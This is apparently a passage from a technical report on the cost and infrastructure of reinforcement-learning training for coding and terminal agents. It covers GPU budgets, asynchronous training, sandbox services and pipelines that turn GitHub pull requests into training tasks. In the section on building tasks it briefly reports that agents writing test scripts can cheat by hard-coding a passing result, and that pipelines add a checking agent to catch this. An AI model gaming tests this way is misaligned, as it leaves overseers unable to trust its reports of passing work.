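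Limited GPU memory can slow long rollouts further. To avoid repeating work, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token in the rollout, about 147 kilobytes per token for this model. An 80-gigabyte GPU that holds the model's weights has room for about 43 rollouts of 10,000 tokens but only 4 of 100,000. Each time the GPU reads the weights, it produces one token for every rollout it holds, so in the worst case the longer rollouts take ten times as long per token and a hundred times as long per rollout. Real runs should be faster because the GPU can read tool output in bulk instead of producing it token by token, and because newer models such as Qwen3.5 use a kind of attention that needs less memory in most layers.

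The next table estimates the GPU-hours needed for 100,000 rollouts, roughly the number in the DeepSWE run. It starts from the AppWorld speed and assumes that speed is inversely proportional to the number of active parameters. The last column multiplies the GPU time per token by 2.4 to allow for attention.

| Model | 10,000 tokens per rollout | 100,000 tokens, same speed | 100,000 tokens, with attention |
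|---|---|---|---|
| 8B dense | 430 GPU-hours ($1,500) | 4,300 ($15,000) | 10,000 ($36,000) |
| 32B dense | 1,700 ($6,000) | 17,000 ($60,000) | 41,000 ($140,000) |
| 480B mixture-of-experts, 35B active | 1,800 ($6,400) | 18,000 ($64,000) | 44,000 ($150,000) |

These estimates are rough, and probably too low for software tasks. The table is based on a 32-billion-parameter model processing about 580,000 tokens per GPU-hour, but the run by Cao and colleagues could have processed at most about 456,000, even if every rollout had reached its limit. Among small models, GPU-hours rise more slowly with size than they do in the table. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the average run took 64 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and 122 for the 9-billion one, about twice as many for a model more than four times the size.

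The bottom row is the least reliable because it leaves out the memory that the inactive parameters take up. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. That is 7.7 terabytes, which fills 96 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each and leaves no room for rollouts. Generating rollouts at the same time as training needs another 12 GPUs. The smallest workable cluster would then rent for about $380 per hour, or $9,000 per day, and communication between so many GPUs would slow training further. A group can avoid much of this by using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, but it still has to generate every rollout with the full model.

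### Failed runs, ablations and evaluation

All these estimates cover one successful run. A group usually pays for some failed runs first. Research teams also pay for ablations, which repeat a run with one ingredient changed to find out what that ingredient contributes. An outside group that copies a published recipe can skip most ablations, but it cannot count on avoiding failed runs.

Ablations together often use far more GPU-hours than the main run. Pu and colleagues ran six for AppWorld. If five each took about as long as the main run and the one with small groups took a quarter as long, the six used around 14,000 GPU-hours, about five times as many as the main run. The study in *How Much, Then Where* used about 9,520 A100-hours in total, including 6,912 for 144 main runs, or under 50 for each trained agent.

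Figures for failed runs are rarer and vary widely. He and colleagues estimated that failed runs, pilots and the tuning of settings used about 1,000 of the 48,000 GPU-hours in their original study, or 2%. In *Athanor*, 26 of 500 jobs failed, mostly because of errors in code the AI agents had written. Both projects ran many small jobs, so each failure wasted little compute.

Failed attempts at large runs can use more GPU-hours. The DeepSWE team tried RL on four versions of the model that had first been trained to imitate Claude, and saw no improvement after 100 iterations. The team does not report how much compute this took. If each attempt used the final run's hardware and batch size, it would have taken about 4,600 GPU-hours, and the four together would have taken twice as many as the successful run. The team also tried two other sets of tasks with little success. Pu and colleagues' early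 AppWorld runs stalled at a score of about 47% because the environment was silently corrupting its own state. After they repaired it, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%. They do not say how many runs they lost to this problem.

The self-distillation study gives the most detailed record of training failures. Of its 132 runs, 16 ended with a validation score below 5, and 9 finished at least 20 points below their own peak; some runs did both. More than half of the 16 trained the smallest model on ScienceWorld, where nearly every method failed. Plain GRPO ended below 5 in only one of its twelve settings. It also used less compute than most of the ten alternatives, and only two of them beat its average score, so an outside group has little reason to start with a more complex method.

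A group can save GPU-hours by stopping bad runs early, but bad runs are hard to identify early. Five of the 33 WebShop runs ended at or near zero and used 342 of the benchmark's 1,912 GPU-hours. None of the five scored above its starting point, so a simple rule could have ended them long before the last step. The same rule might have missed a bad run elsewhere, and a stricter rule would have stopped an ALFWorld run that reached 60% by step 35, stayed below 5% from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79%.

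Evaluation also needs its own GPU-hours. Zhong and colleagues used 1,515 GPU-hours for validation during training, which added 14% to the 10,581 hours of training, and their total excludes the final tests. In *Athanor*, evaluation took 22% of the available GPU-hours. For a group repeating a published recipe on a similar model, twice the formula's estimate seems a sensible minimum budget, which covers one successful run, its evaluation, and most of the GPU-hours of one failed run.

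## Running many long rollouts at once: idle GPUs and sandboxes

A full run is often slower than the pilot a group bases its estimate on, because it runs hundreds or thousands of rollouts at once. Much of the lost time comes from GPUs waiting for slow rollouts and rollouts waiting for sandboxes.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the generator produces a whole batch of rollouts with one version of the weights. The trainer then updates the weights, and only after that does the generator start the next batch. The trainer therefore has to wait for the last rollout to end. If all the rollouts begin together, the share still running, averaged over the whole wait, is

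$$\text{average share running} = \frac{\text{mean duration}}{\text{longest duration}}$$

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, the longest response in each step was over five times the average length, and sometimes nine. If duration were proportional to length, a synchronous system would have only 11% to 20% of its rollouts running on average.

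The GPUs still working also slow down, because a GPU generates text most efficiently when it holds many rollouts. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the output of a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128. A GPU with only its last three or four rollouts left produces tokens at a small fraction of its full speed. Renting more GPUs barely helps, because each one then holds fewer rollouts and the longest rollout takes about as long as before.

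Agents make the problem worse because their tools also vary in speed. Some systems wait for every sandbox to finish a turn before the model starts the next one, and Gao and colleagues found that this wait increases rollout time by up to 21.3%. Letting each rollout continue at its own pace avoids the wait. In a test with artificial tool delays averaging 10 seconds per turn, this change made steps 1.23 to 2.27 times faster, with the largest gain when the delays varied most.

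Another remedy is oversampling, which means starting more rollouts than the trainer needs and cancelling those still running once enough have finished. It made rollouts up to 1.62 times faster in a mathematics experiment by Gao and colleagues. But the cancelled rollouts have already used GPU time. They also tend to be the long ones, so the model trains mostly on attempts that finish quickly, which makes oversampling poorly suited to training long-horizon agents.

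### Training while rollouts continue

Asynchronous training gives the generator and the trainer separate GPUs and runs them at the same time. In the simplest version, the trainer works on one batch while the generator produces the next. The generator still has to wait for the slowest rollout in each batch.

Piché and colleagues removed that wait with in-flight weight updates. The generator keeps a fixed number of rollouts going and replaces each one as soon as it finishes. Finished rollouts enter a queue, and the trainer takes a batch from it to update the weights. The generator then pauses briefly, loads the new weights, and continues every unfinished rollout from where it stopped, so different versions of the model may write different parts of one rollout. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) used this method at Prime Intellect, an outside start-up, to train the 106-billion-parameter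 GLM-4.5-Air-Base on up to 512 H200 GPUs. They considered it critical for long rollouts.

Piché and colleagues report learning about twice as fast as a conventional system on 128 H100s, but they trained on mathematics problems without tools and estimated the conventional system's speed from smaller tests. Gao and colleagues' evidence is more relevant because they trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of agent tasks. Overlapping generation and training alone made steps 1.52 times as fast as in a well-tuned synchronous system. Their system, RollArt, was 2.05 times as fast as the synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as overlap alone, and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL, an earlier asynchronous design. Gao and colleagues wrote their own versions of the three systems they compared it with, so these ratios may not hold for the original software.

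Part of RollArt's advantage comes from using two types of GPU. It sends tasks with many short turns to H800s, which compute faster, and tasks with long responses to cheaper H20s, which read memory faster. An outside group that rents only one type of GPU doesn't get this part of the advantage, but it can still gain from overlapping, because common open-source frameworks support asynchronous training.

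### How stale a rollout can be

Asynchronous training makes rollouts stale. Staleness is the number of weight updates between the model version that produced a rollout and the version the trainer is about to update. GRPO assumes the two versions are the same. A stale rollout shows which choices worked for an older version, but the current version may behave differently.

Trainers partly correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the generator wrote it:

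$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

If the old version chose a token with probability 0.2 and the current version gives it 0.3, the token's weight is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The generator has to record the old probabilities as it produces tokens because the version can change within a single rollout, as *Li²SAO* (2026) points out. Very large weights make updates erratic, so trainers cap them. *Motif 3* (2026), a model report, describes a run that kept the weights between 0.2 and 5.0 and limited staleness to one update.

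Long rollouts become stale even if the trainer uses them as soon as they finish. Piché and colleagues give the maximum lag, in updates, as

$$\text{maximum lag} = \left\lceil \frac{\text{time to generate the longest rollout}}{\text{time per training step}} \right\rceil$$

If a rollout lasts 60 minutes and the trainer updates the weights every 5 minutes, the weights that generated the first tokens are 12 versions old by the end. Time in the queue adds to this lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures the lag from generation and from queueing separately. A group can shorten the queue, but the lag from generation grows with longer horizons and faster trainers.

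Most systems discard rollouts that exceed a staleness limit. With a limit of four updates in this example, the system would throw away every rollout longer than about 20 minutes, after paying for it. A loose limit wastes less GPU time but may harm learning, and published experience differs on where to set it:

- In preliminary experiments on software repair, four steps was too much, according to NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026).
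- Gao and colleagues chose a limit of one. A limit of two gave faster learning at first but slightly slower progress later. Raising the limit as far as six made steps at most 1.22 times faster.
- Chen and colleagues allowed 16 steps in two of the experiments described below.
- Piché and colleagues found conventional training on mathematics stable with 32 updates per round of generation, but it diverged with 64.

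These numbers are not directly comparable, because one update with a high learning rate can change a model more than several with a low one. For a new agent project, a limit of one or two updates seems a sensible start. The group can raise it if the system discards many rollouts, and check whether the validation score falls.

### How many rollouts fit in memory

Running more rollouts at once keeps the GPUs busier, but the GPUs' cache of intermediate results has to hold all of them. A rough ceiling is

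$$\text{rollouts at once} \approx \frac{\text{cache capacity in tokens}}{\text{average rollout length in tokens}}$$

By the figures in the previous section, an 80-gigabyte GPU running Qwen3-8B has room in its cache for about 430,000 tokens. Holding 512 rollouts would take about 12 such GPUs at 10,000 tokens per rollout and about 120 at 100,000 tokens. These GPU counts are somewhat high, because unfinished rollouts have not yet reached full length. A system that runs out of room has to drop some rollouts from the cache and reprocess their whole history when they resume.

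The maximum number of rollouts per GPU also falls during training if rollouts get longer. If the average grew from 10,000 tokens to 30,000, each GPU could hold 14 rollouts instead of 43. Chen and colleagues gave each machine a terabyte of overflow space for the cache in their GLM-5 run, in which tool calls per rollout more than doubled.

### Four experiments on large models

Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis trained coding agents in four set-ups and published the results in June 2026. The generator was the slower part in all four.

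| Model | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Time the trainer spent waiting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 64 | 192 | 30% | Long responses of very uneven length |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% | Tasks too easy |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning version | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30–60% | Sandboxes that failed to start |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version, with paused rollouts | 32 | 64 | 60% | Few tasks solved |

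In the first experiment, the model wrote long passages of reasoning, and some rollouts took far longer than others. The team started many more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them. The trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second, but the generator delivered only 1.95, so the trainer should have been idle about 29% of the time (1 − 1.95/2.75), which is close to the measured 30%. Readers can use the same calculation to check other reports.

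Chen and colleagues also report a trainer utilisation of 10.5%, which is the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic that went into useful model computation, not the share of time the trainer was busy. Idle time wasted the equivalent of about 19 of the 256 GPUs, and discarded rollouts probably wasted more. If the discarded rollouts used as much GPU time on average as the ones the team kept, they took up the equivalent of 115 GPUs.

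In the GLM-5 run, the main problem was that every rollout passed in 55% of groups, which left nothing to learn from in those groups. The trainer waited 74% of the time, equivalent to 95 idle GPUs, or about $8,000 per day at $3.49 per GPU-hour. Harder tasks would have helped more than extra hardware. Replacing all the easy problems with ones that gave a training signal would have produced about 2.2 times as much to train on from the same number of rollouts, although harder problems would probably also take longer.

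Moving GPUs from an idle trainer to the generator can slow training down. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QWENGYRE*, tried it on a 32-machine Alibaba system. Cutting the trainer from 16 machines to 8 lengthened a 12-step run from 25.1 hours to 27.0. Rollouts finished in bursts, the smaller trainer took longer to process each burst, and new rollouts could not start until it had finished. The model's memory needs also set a minimum size for the trainer.

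The third experiment used sandboxes from Modal, a cloud company. When Chen and colleagues ran 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes never started and others took an hour to start. The team cut the number to 96, which left the generator short of work, and later ran 256 and then 360. Modal eventually traced the failures to a resource limit on the team's account, and running many rollouts at once was stable after it raised the limit. Slow rollouts were a separate problem. Between 3% and 8% reached the 128,000-token limit, and one took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours.

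In the fourth experiment, the framework paused slow rollouts when a batch was full or new weights arrived, and resumed them in a later batch. This saves the work already done, but it requires a sandbox that survives the pause. If the sandbox failed during the pause, the team had no way to restore it and marked the rollout as failed. A resumed rollout also started in a repository that an older version of the model had partly edited. The newer version might not have made those edits, but the final reward applied to the whole rollout.

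Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low solve rate, but they did not test this by running the same experiment without pauses. In-flight updates cause a milder form of the same problem, because a new version of the model continues from files that an older version changed.

### Processor cores and command delays

Sandboxes run on CPUs, and NVIDIA estimates that each software-repair rollout needs about one core. Its experiments used 16 tasks per step and 32 rollouts per task, so each step's 512 rollouts needed about 512 cores. NVIDIA ran 32 rollouts on each of 16 GPU machines, using the CPUs already in them. It expects this setup to be insufficient for harder tasks. An outside group that rents GPU machines should therefore check how many CPU cores they include before paying for a separate sandbox service.

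A step with 512 rollouts took NVIDIA about 20 minutes at best, compared with about seven minutes in its other training environments. At 20 minutes a step, 200 steps would take about 67 hours. The DeepSWE run, which also had 512 rollouts per step, averaged about 43 minutes a step.

The number of cores per sandbox is partly a choice, because a sandbox does nothing while the model is writing, so several can share a core. The Nebius team requested half a core per sandbox. Senghaas and colleagues aimed for 256 sandboxes per machine, each able to use spare capacity for short bursts. Too much sharing slows commands or makes them time out.

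The software that manages the sandboxes can be a bottleneck even when there are enough cores. Many groups use Kubernetes, the standard open-source system for running containers across a cluster. It usually sends each command through a central server that logs every request. Senghaas and colleagues measured delays of 2.5 seconds per command with thousands of sandboxes, which would add more than two minutes to a 50-turn rollout. They wrote a gateway that sends commands directly to the sandboxes.

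*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar service at Amazon that has run up to 11,858 sandboxes at once. A command that did nothing took 2.0 milliseconds in Sandman, 14.3 in one open-source alternative and 203.5 in another. Over 150 commands, those delays add up to 0.3, 2.1 and 31 seconds. Replacing Kubernetes's usual route at large scale can save minutes per rollout, but choosing between two reasonably fast services saves only seconds.

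### Start-up time and failed starts

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of running sandboxes: single containers, a commercial sandbox service, containers managed by Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. They ran fixed sequences of commands, with no model involved, and repeated each test 100 times. The commercial service started sandboxes fastest, but all five authors work for Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes.

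For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included copying a repository, applying a fix and running tests, the slowest took about 1.9 times as long, because the work itself took most of the time. A sequence of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, the difference comes to 5,316 worker-hours, where a worker is one machine running one sandbox.

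That total is less of a concern for an outside group. A run of 100,000 rollouts, about the size of DeepSWE's, would lose around 530 worker-hours on ordinary processors, which are much cheaper than GPUs. An extra 19 seconds per rollout is also small next to a 20-minute training step. The study doesn't count the time GPUs might spend waiting for a slow sandbox, but in an asynchronous system they can usually work on other rollouts.

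Sandboxes that fail to start can delay training more than those that start slowly. Gao and colleagues timed the training of Qwen3-8B on software tasks with 32 GPUs. A normal step took 366 seconds, of which 54% was spent generating the model's output, 23% updating the weights and 15% starting the sandboxes. When some sandboxes failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and start-up accounted for 78% of the rollout time. Such failures affected about one step in ten. At those averages, they would lengthen a run by about 4%, though the delay in a single step can be much longer. *LEGO-RL* (2026) also reports set-up times that are short on average but occasionally very long.

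Many of the delays came from hundreds of machines downloading sandbox images at once. Public image libraries also limit how fast one user can download. Gao and colleagues put copies of the images in a cache inside their cluster. More than 99.99% of sandbox starts then succeeded, nearly all within a minute. A smaller group can do the same by copying its images to a private library before training begins.

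### Sandboxes without containers

A group can also avoid large images. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout a private directory and uses two standard Linux features, mount namespaces and chroot, to hide the machine's other files from the rollout. The system unpacks a compressed copy of the repository and its Python packages into that directory. It needs no container software, which helps on university clusters where users lack permission to run containers.

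| | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Storage for SWE-smith, a set of 50,000 training tasks | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Average set-up time (3B model) | 89 seconds | 24 seconds |
| SWE-bench Verified score before and after RL (7B model) | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| Rollout time, 128 sandboxes on one machine | 361 seconds | 236 seconds |
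| Rollout time, 256 sandboxes on one machine | 431 seconds | 551 seconds |
| Rollout time, 256 sandboxes on two machines | 416 seconds | 259 seconds |

The trained models performed about equally well, so the lighter sandboxes did not noticeably harm learning. They lost their speed advantage when one machine ran 256 of them, because they competed for its disk and processors. A pilot with 64 sandboxes would not have revealed this problem. Adding a second machine restored the advantage.

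Only about 20,000 of the 50,000 SWE-smith tasks worked with the method's default installation commands, and Yuan and colleagues dropped the rest from training. The method runs only on Linux and is better suited to tasks that need Python packages than to tasks that need special system software. It also isolates code less well than a container does, and Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for untrusted code. An agent in training writes and runs code that nobody has reviewed, so a group should at least keep these sandboxes off any machine that holds passwords or valuable data.

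### How developers run the longest rollouts

Developers with more hardware train on much longer tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, to write whole code repositories from a description. Rollouts used about 700,000 tokens each, and on 61% of the tasks, the slowest of the 16 rollouts took at least four hours. The model's score on a benchmark of such tasks rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps.

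As rollouts finish, the system moves blocks of GPUs from generation to training. It sends the remaining rollouts' requests to other GPUs without restarting those rollouts' sandboxes. The 48 steps took 75 hours, compared with 91 hours when all the GPUs had to switch together and 135 hours when each GPU was fixed to either generation or training.

The run used 192 machines. If each had eight GPUs, the run took about 116,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $400,000 at $3.49 per GPU-hour. With 512 rollouts per step, each rollout would have taken 4.7 GPU-hours, compared with 37 GPU-seconds in the AppWorld run. Few outside groups could copy the method, because every block of GPUs has to be large enough to train the model by itself. Most would have to choose shorter tasks or a smaller model.

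### Finding the cause of a slow run

| Symptom | Likely causes | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer is idle and the generator is busy | Long rollouts, or many discarded rollouts and unanimous groups | How many rollouts started, finished and reached the trainer |
| Both are idle | Sandboxes that are slow to start, or one very slow rollout | The slowest start-up times, since averages hide them |
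| Commands time out | Crowded machines, overloaded management software, or a program that never ends | Whether the same command finishes on an empty machine |
| Containers keep running after their rollouts end | Cancelled or timed-out requests that nobody cleaned up | The number of live sandboxes against the number of live rollouts |
| New sandboxes fail to start | An account limit, exhausted credit, or a download limit | Quotas and credit, before the run begins |

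When a training program's request for a sandbox times out, the sandbox may still start and sit idle. Abandoned sandboxes then use up the account's quota, and new ones fail. Chen and colleagues lost many runs, often late, to abandoned sandboxes and exhausted resources or credit, and believe that many of these errors were detectable before launch. Sandman is still responsible for deleting a sandbox after the request for it has timed out. A group without such a service can write a small script that regularly deletes any sandbox with no matching rollout.

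Timeouts can also be so common that they go unnoticed. In the container runs by Yuan and colleagues, 128 sandboxes shared 32 cores, and an average of nearly one command per rollout reached the 60-second time limit, so a rollout of about six minutes lost up to a minute. The lighter sandboxes had fewer than half as many timeouts on the same number of cores, so the models' code was probably not the only cause.

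Sandbox failures can also corrupt the training signal. Suppose eight rollouts would all have passed, but one sandbox crashes and the grader gives that rollout a zero. That rollout then gets an advantage of −2.65 for a failure the model didn't cause. Senghaas and colleagues exclude such rollouts from the update, which requires a grader that reports crashes separately from failed tests.

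## Building software and terminal environments

Training environments for software agents can be built from the millions of past bug fixes recorded on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code. A fix that came with a bug report and a new test already contains most of a training task. It still needs a container in which the old code installs and runs, and building that container is most of the work. For agents that use a command line, language models can now write the whole environment.

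### From a code change to a training task

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, and an issue is a bug report or feature request. The DeepChem task from the Nebius run is typical of tasks made from a pull request and an issue. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Nebius team made such tasks in 20 programming languages. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes made a Python-only collection called OpenSWE. Both teams used language models for most of the steps.

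The first step is to collect pull requests and discard those that cannot become tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues kept merged requests that resolved an issue, added or changed tests, and came from projects with permissive licences. They also dropped little-used repositories, requiring at least 25 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 15 closed issues for the most popular languages. This kept about 20% of the repositories but 80% of the tasks, which saved a lot of work because each repository needs its own installation procedure. Fu and colleagues required only five stars.

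Next, an agent builds the container. It reads the project's documentation, tries to install the software, reads the error messages and tries again. Many attempts fail because old projects often need outdated versions of Python or its libraries. The SWE-rebench V2 agent had one attempt per repository and succeeded on about 20% of them. In a separate test on 103 repositories, allowing ten attempts per repository raised the success rate from 27% to 63%. SWE-rebench V2 reuses each working installation for all of a repository's tasks, whereas OpenSWE builds an environment for every task. To save time, Fu and colleagues prepared a base image for each Python version and copied the repositories from their own disks instead of downloading them for every build.

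The pipeline splits the developer's change into the fix and the new tests. It also needs a script that adds the tests to the old code, runs them and reports the result. Badertdinov and colleagues run the project's whole test suite, which also catches fixes that break something else. The OpenSWE agent runs only the tests relevant to the issue, and writes more if the developer's tests don't cover it.

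The pipeline then runs the script on the old code, where it must fail, and again with the developer's fix, where it must pass. The DeepChem test meets both conditions. Badertdinov and colleagues repeat the validation three times and drop any task whose results change, because an unreliable test would make the rewards partly random.

A task can pass all these checks and still be useless. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the issue requires the full identifier of a code version, but the test accepts only its first seven characters, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. In another, the issue specifies the file and the exact text to change, which leaves almost nothing to learn. The agents that write test scripts can also cheat, for example by hard-coding a successful result. The OpenSWE pipeline uses a second agent to check for this, and SWE-Universe, a similar project, also had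 to guard against it.

Vague issues are harder to remove. Badertdinov and colleagues use three language models to check whether each issue is clear enough to act on, and drop the task if any model flags it. When they tested their prompt on issues already labelled by human annotators, a single model flagged only about 10% of those the annotators had found too vague, although 83% of its flags were correct. Three models should catch more, but many vague tasks probably remain.

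| Stage of SWE-rebench V2 | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| In suitable repositories | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Container works, and tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

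About one pull request in 920 became a task. Cheap filters removed 98% of the pull requests before the pipeline built anything, and about one in 18 of the rest became tasks. The model calls to work out how to install the software cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task, excluding the calls for judging issues and labelling tasks. Building the containers took about 26,400 hours of machine time, or 49 minutes per finished task, and the finished images take up 26 tebibytes of disk.

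### What OpenSWE cost

OpenSWE, released in March 2026, was far more expensive. Fu and colleagues processed about 572,000 pull requests on 64 machines, with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, as the agent that built the environments. About 8% of the pull requests became working environments, for a total of 45,320 from 12,800 repositories.

| Item | Total | Per environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $865,000 | $19.08 |
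| Storage | $13,000 | $0.29 |
| Processors | $7,000 | $0.15 |
| Network | $3,000 | $0.07 |
| Image registry | $3,000 | $0.07 |
| Total | $891,000 | $19.66 |

GPUs account for 97% of the total. The containers run on ordinary processors, but the model that writes and repairs the installation files needs GPUs. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, $865,000 would rent about 1,000 GPUs for the ten days the estimate covers. The work took about two weeks, so the true cost may have been higher.

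Fu and colleagues then looked for tasks of useful difficulty. They had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times, along with 18,800 tasks from the first SWE-rebench, and kept successful rollouts only from tasks that it solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 13,000 rollouts from roughly 9,000 environments. The cost of each environment they kept was therefore

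$$\frac{\$891{,}000 + \$576{,}000}{9{,}000} \approx \$163$$

This is eight times $19.66 because only about a fifth of the environments passed selection, which raises the building cost to $99 for each one kept, and sampling adds another $64. The total is somewhat too high, because part of the sampling money was spent on the SWE-rebench tasks. Splitting the sampling cost in proportion to the number of tasks lowers the total to about $144.

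Most groups can budget less than $163 per task. The 36,000 rejected environments still work, and those that GLM-4.7 solved three or four times may suit a weaker model. Four attempts are also a crude test of difficulty. The rule rejects tasks with zero, three or four successes, so a task that the model solves half the time has a 37.5% chance of being rejected by luck. A team that trains by RL can skip much of this sampling because training shows how hard each task is, but it then pays for the groups of attempts it discards.

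Fu and colleagues tested the collection by training two Qwen2.5 base models to imitate the selected rollouts. The table gives the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified in two common harnesses, SWE-Agent and OpenHands.

| Training data | 32B, SWE-Agent | 32B, OpenHands | 72B, SWE-Agent | 72B, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 51.4% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 59.8% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
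| Both | 61.4% | 60.3% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Training on OpenSWE helped the smaller model a great deal. The larger one scored only 2.6 points higher than it did after training on SWE-rebench, which was already free to download. None of these models had RL training, so the scores are weak evidence of how useful the environments are for RL.

Fu and colleagues also report that scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, with no sign of levelling off, and conclude that more environments would help further. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the curves seem to measure mainly the effect of repeated training on the same rollouts. Five passes over 13,000 rollouts, at 128 per step, take about 508 steps, which is close to where the published curves end.

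### Cheaper pipelines and what their prices leave out

Other pipelines have much lower published costs. In *MEnvAgent*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Baidu and the Harbin Institute of Technology tested their system of the same name and an earlier one, SWE-Factory, on 1,000 pull requests in ten programming languages. They ran each system once with Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, and once with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Model calls cost less than $0.50 per attempted task in every language except C++, where MEnvAgent with Gemini cost $0.57.

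Most attempts fail, however, so the price per attempt has to be divided by the success rate. The table averages over the ten languages.

| System and model | Model calls per attempt | Success rate | Model calls per valid environment | Building time per valid environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEnvAgent, Kimi-K2 | $0.10 | 35.7% | $0.29 | 2.6 hours |
| SWE-Factory, Kimi-K2 | $0.08 | 26.2% | $0.29 | 6.7 hours |
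| MEnvAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | $0.35 | 41.1% | $0.86 | 2.6 hours |
| SWE-Factory, Gemini 3 Flash | $0.14 | 33.3% | $0.42 | 5.2 hours |

MEnvAgent saves time by trying to adapt an existing environment from the same repository before it builds a new one. In one example, the tests for a home-automation program failed because a library was missing, and a single installation command fixed the problem. When the test set had ten tasks from each Python repository, reuse worked for 39% of the tasks and cut the average time from 71 to 39 minutes.

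Success also depends heavily on the programming language. With Kimi-K2, MEnvAgent succeeded on 61% of Go tasks and 53% of Python tasks, but only 7% of C++ tasks. Many C++ builds ran out of memory or used unusual build tools. At a 7% success rate, $0.57 attempts with Gemini would cost about $8 per valid environment.

These prices cover only model calls. They exclude storage, the screening of candidates beforehand, any sampling to measure difficulty, and the engineers who run the pipeline. They also exclude building time, which would be about 26,000 hours for 10,000 valid environments. Guo and colleagues found that one machine could run only 10 to 15 builds at once, so it would need more than two months to finish. They rebuilt their system to run on a Kubernetes cluster, where it handled over 1,000 builds at a time.

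For each valid Python environment, MEnvAgent with Kimi-K2 spent about $0.21 on model calls, while OpenSWE spent $19.08 on GPUs. Part of the gap comes from the success rate, which was 53% for MEnvAgent and 8% for OpenSWE. MEnvAgent used only repositories with at least 1,000 stars, and well-maintained projects are presumably easier to install. The rest comes from the cost of each attempt, which was $0.11 for MEnvAgent and $1.51 for OpenSWE. At Kimi-K2's input price, $1.51 would buy 2.5 million tokens, about 18 times as many as MEnvAgent read per Python task. Either the OpenSWE agents did far more work on each pull request or many of the rented GPUs sat idle. A group that needs a few thousand environments will probably spend less if it pays for its model by the token than if it rents GPUs.

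### Terminal tasks written by models

Terminal agents do general work at a command line, such as searching logs, repairing a database or configuring a server. GitHub has no large collection of such tasks with tests, so several teams use language models to generate them. The usual benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks curated by people.

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, from Stanford and Microsoft Research, generate each task in four stages:

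1. A model writes a request from a randomly chosen category, level of complexity and scenario. It also writes a hidden description of the correct result.
2. The model writes a container and tests of its starting state. If the tests fail, it sees the errors and tries again, up to three times.
3. The model writes the final tests from the hidden description, and the pipeline confirms that they do not already pass at the start.
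4. OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

The last stage filtered out about half of the candidate tasks and left 3,255. It must have taken around 100,000 attempts by o3, but Gandhi and colleagues do not give the price. This stage removes impossible tasks but not easy ones, and o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks on all 16 attempts.

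Training was cheap. Two small models each took about two days on four A100s, or 192 GPU-hours, which would cost about $670 per model at $3.49 per GPU-hour. An 8-billion-parameter model took eight hours on eight newer B200s. Its score rose from 42.6% to 59.0% on held-out tasks from the same generator as its training tasks, but only from 1.1% to 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about five more of the 89 tasks.

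*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reached much higher scores. The project, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, first appeared in June 2026. The team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write tasks from random combinations of nine attributes, including the subject area, the programming language, the imagined user and the number of commands needed. Some tasks come with an image, a recording or a compiled program that the agent has to examine with ordinary command-line tools. The graders also vary. One might require a program to run 1.3 times faster than a reference version, while another might require a filter to block every malicious input and leave every harmless one alone.

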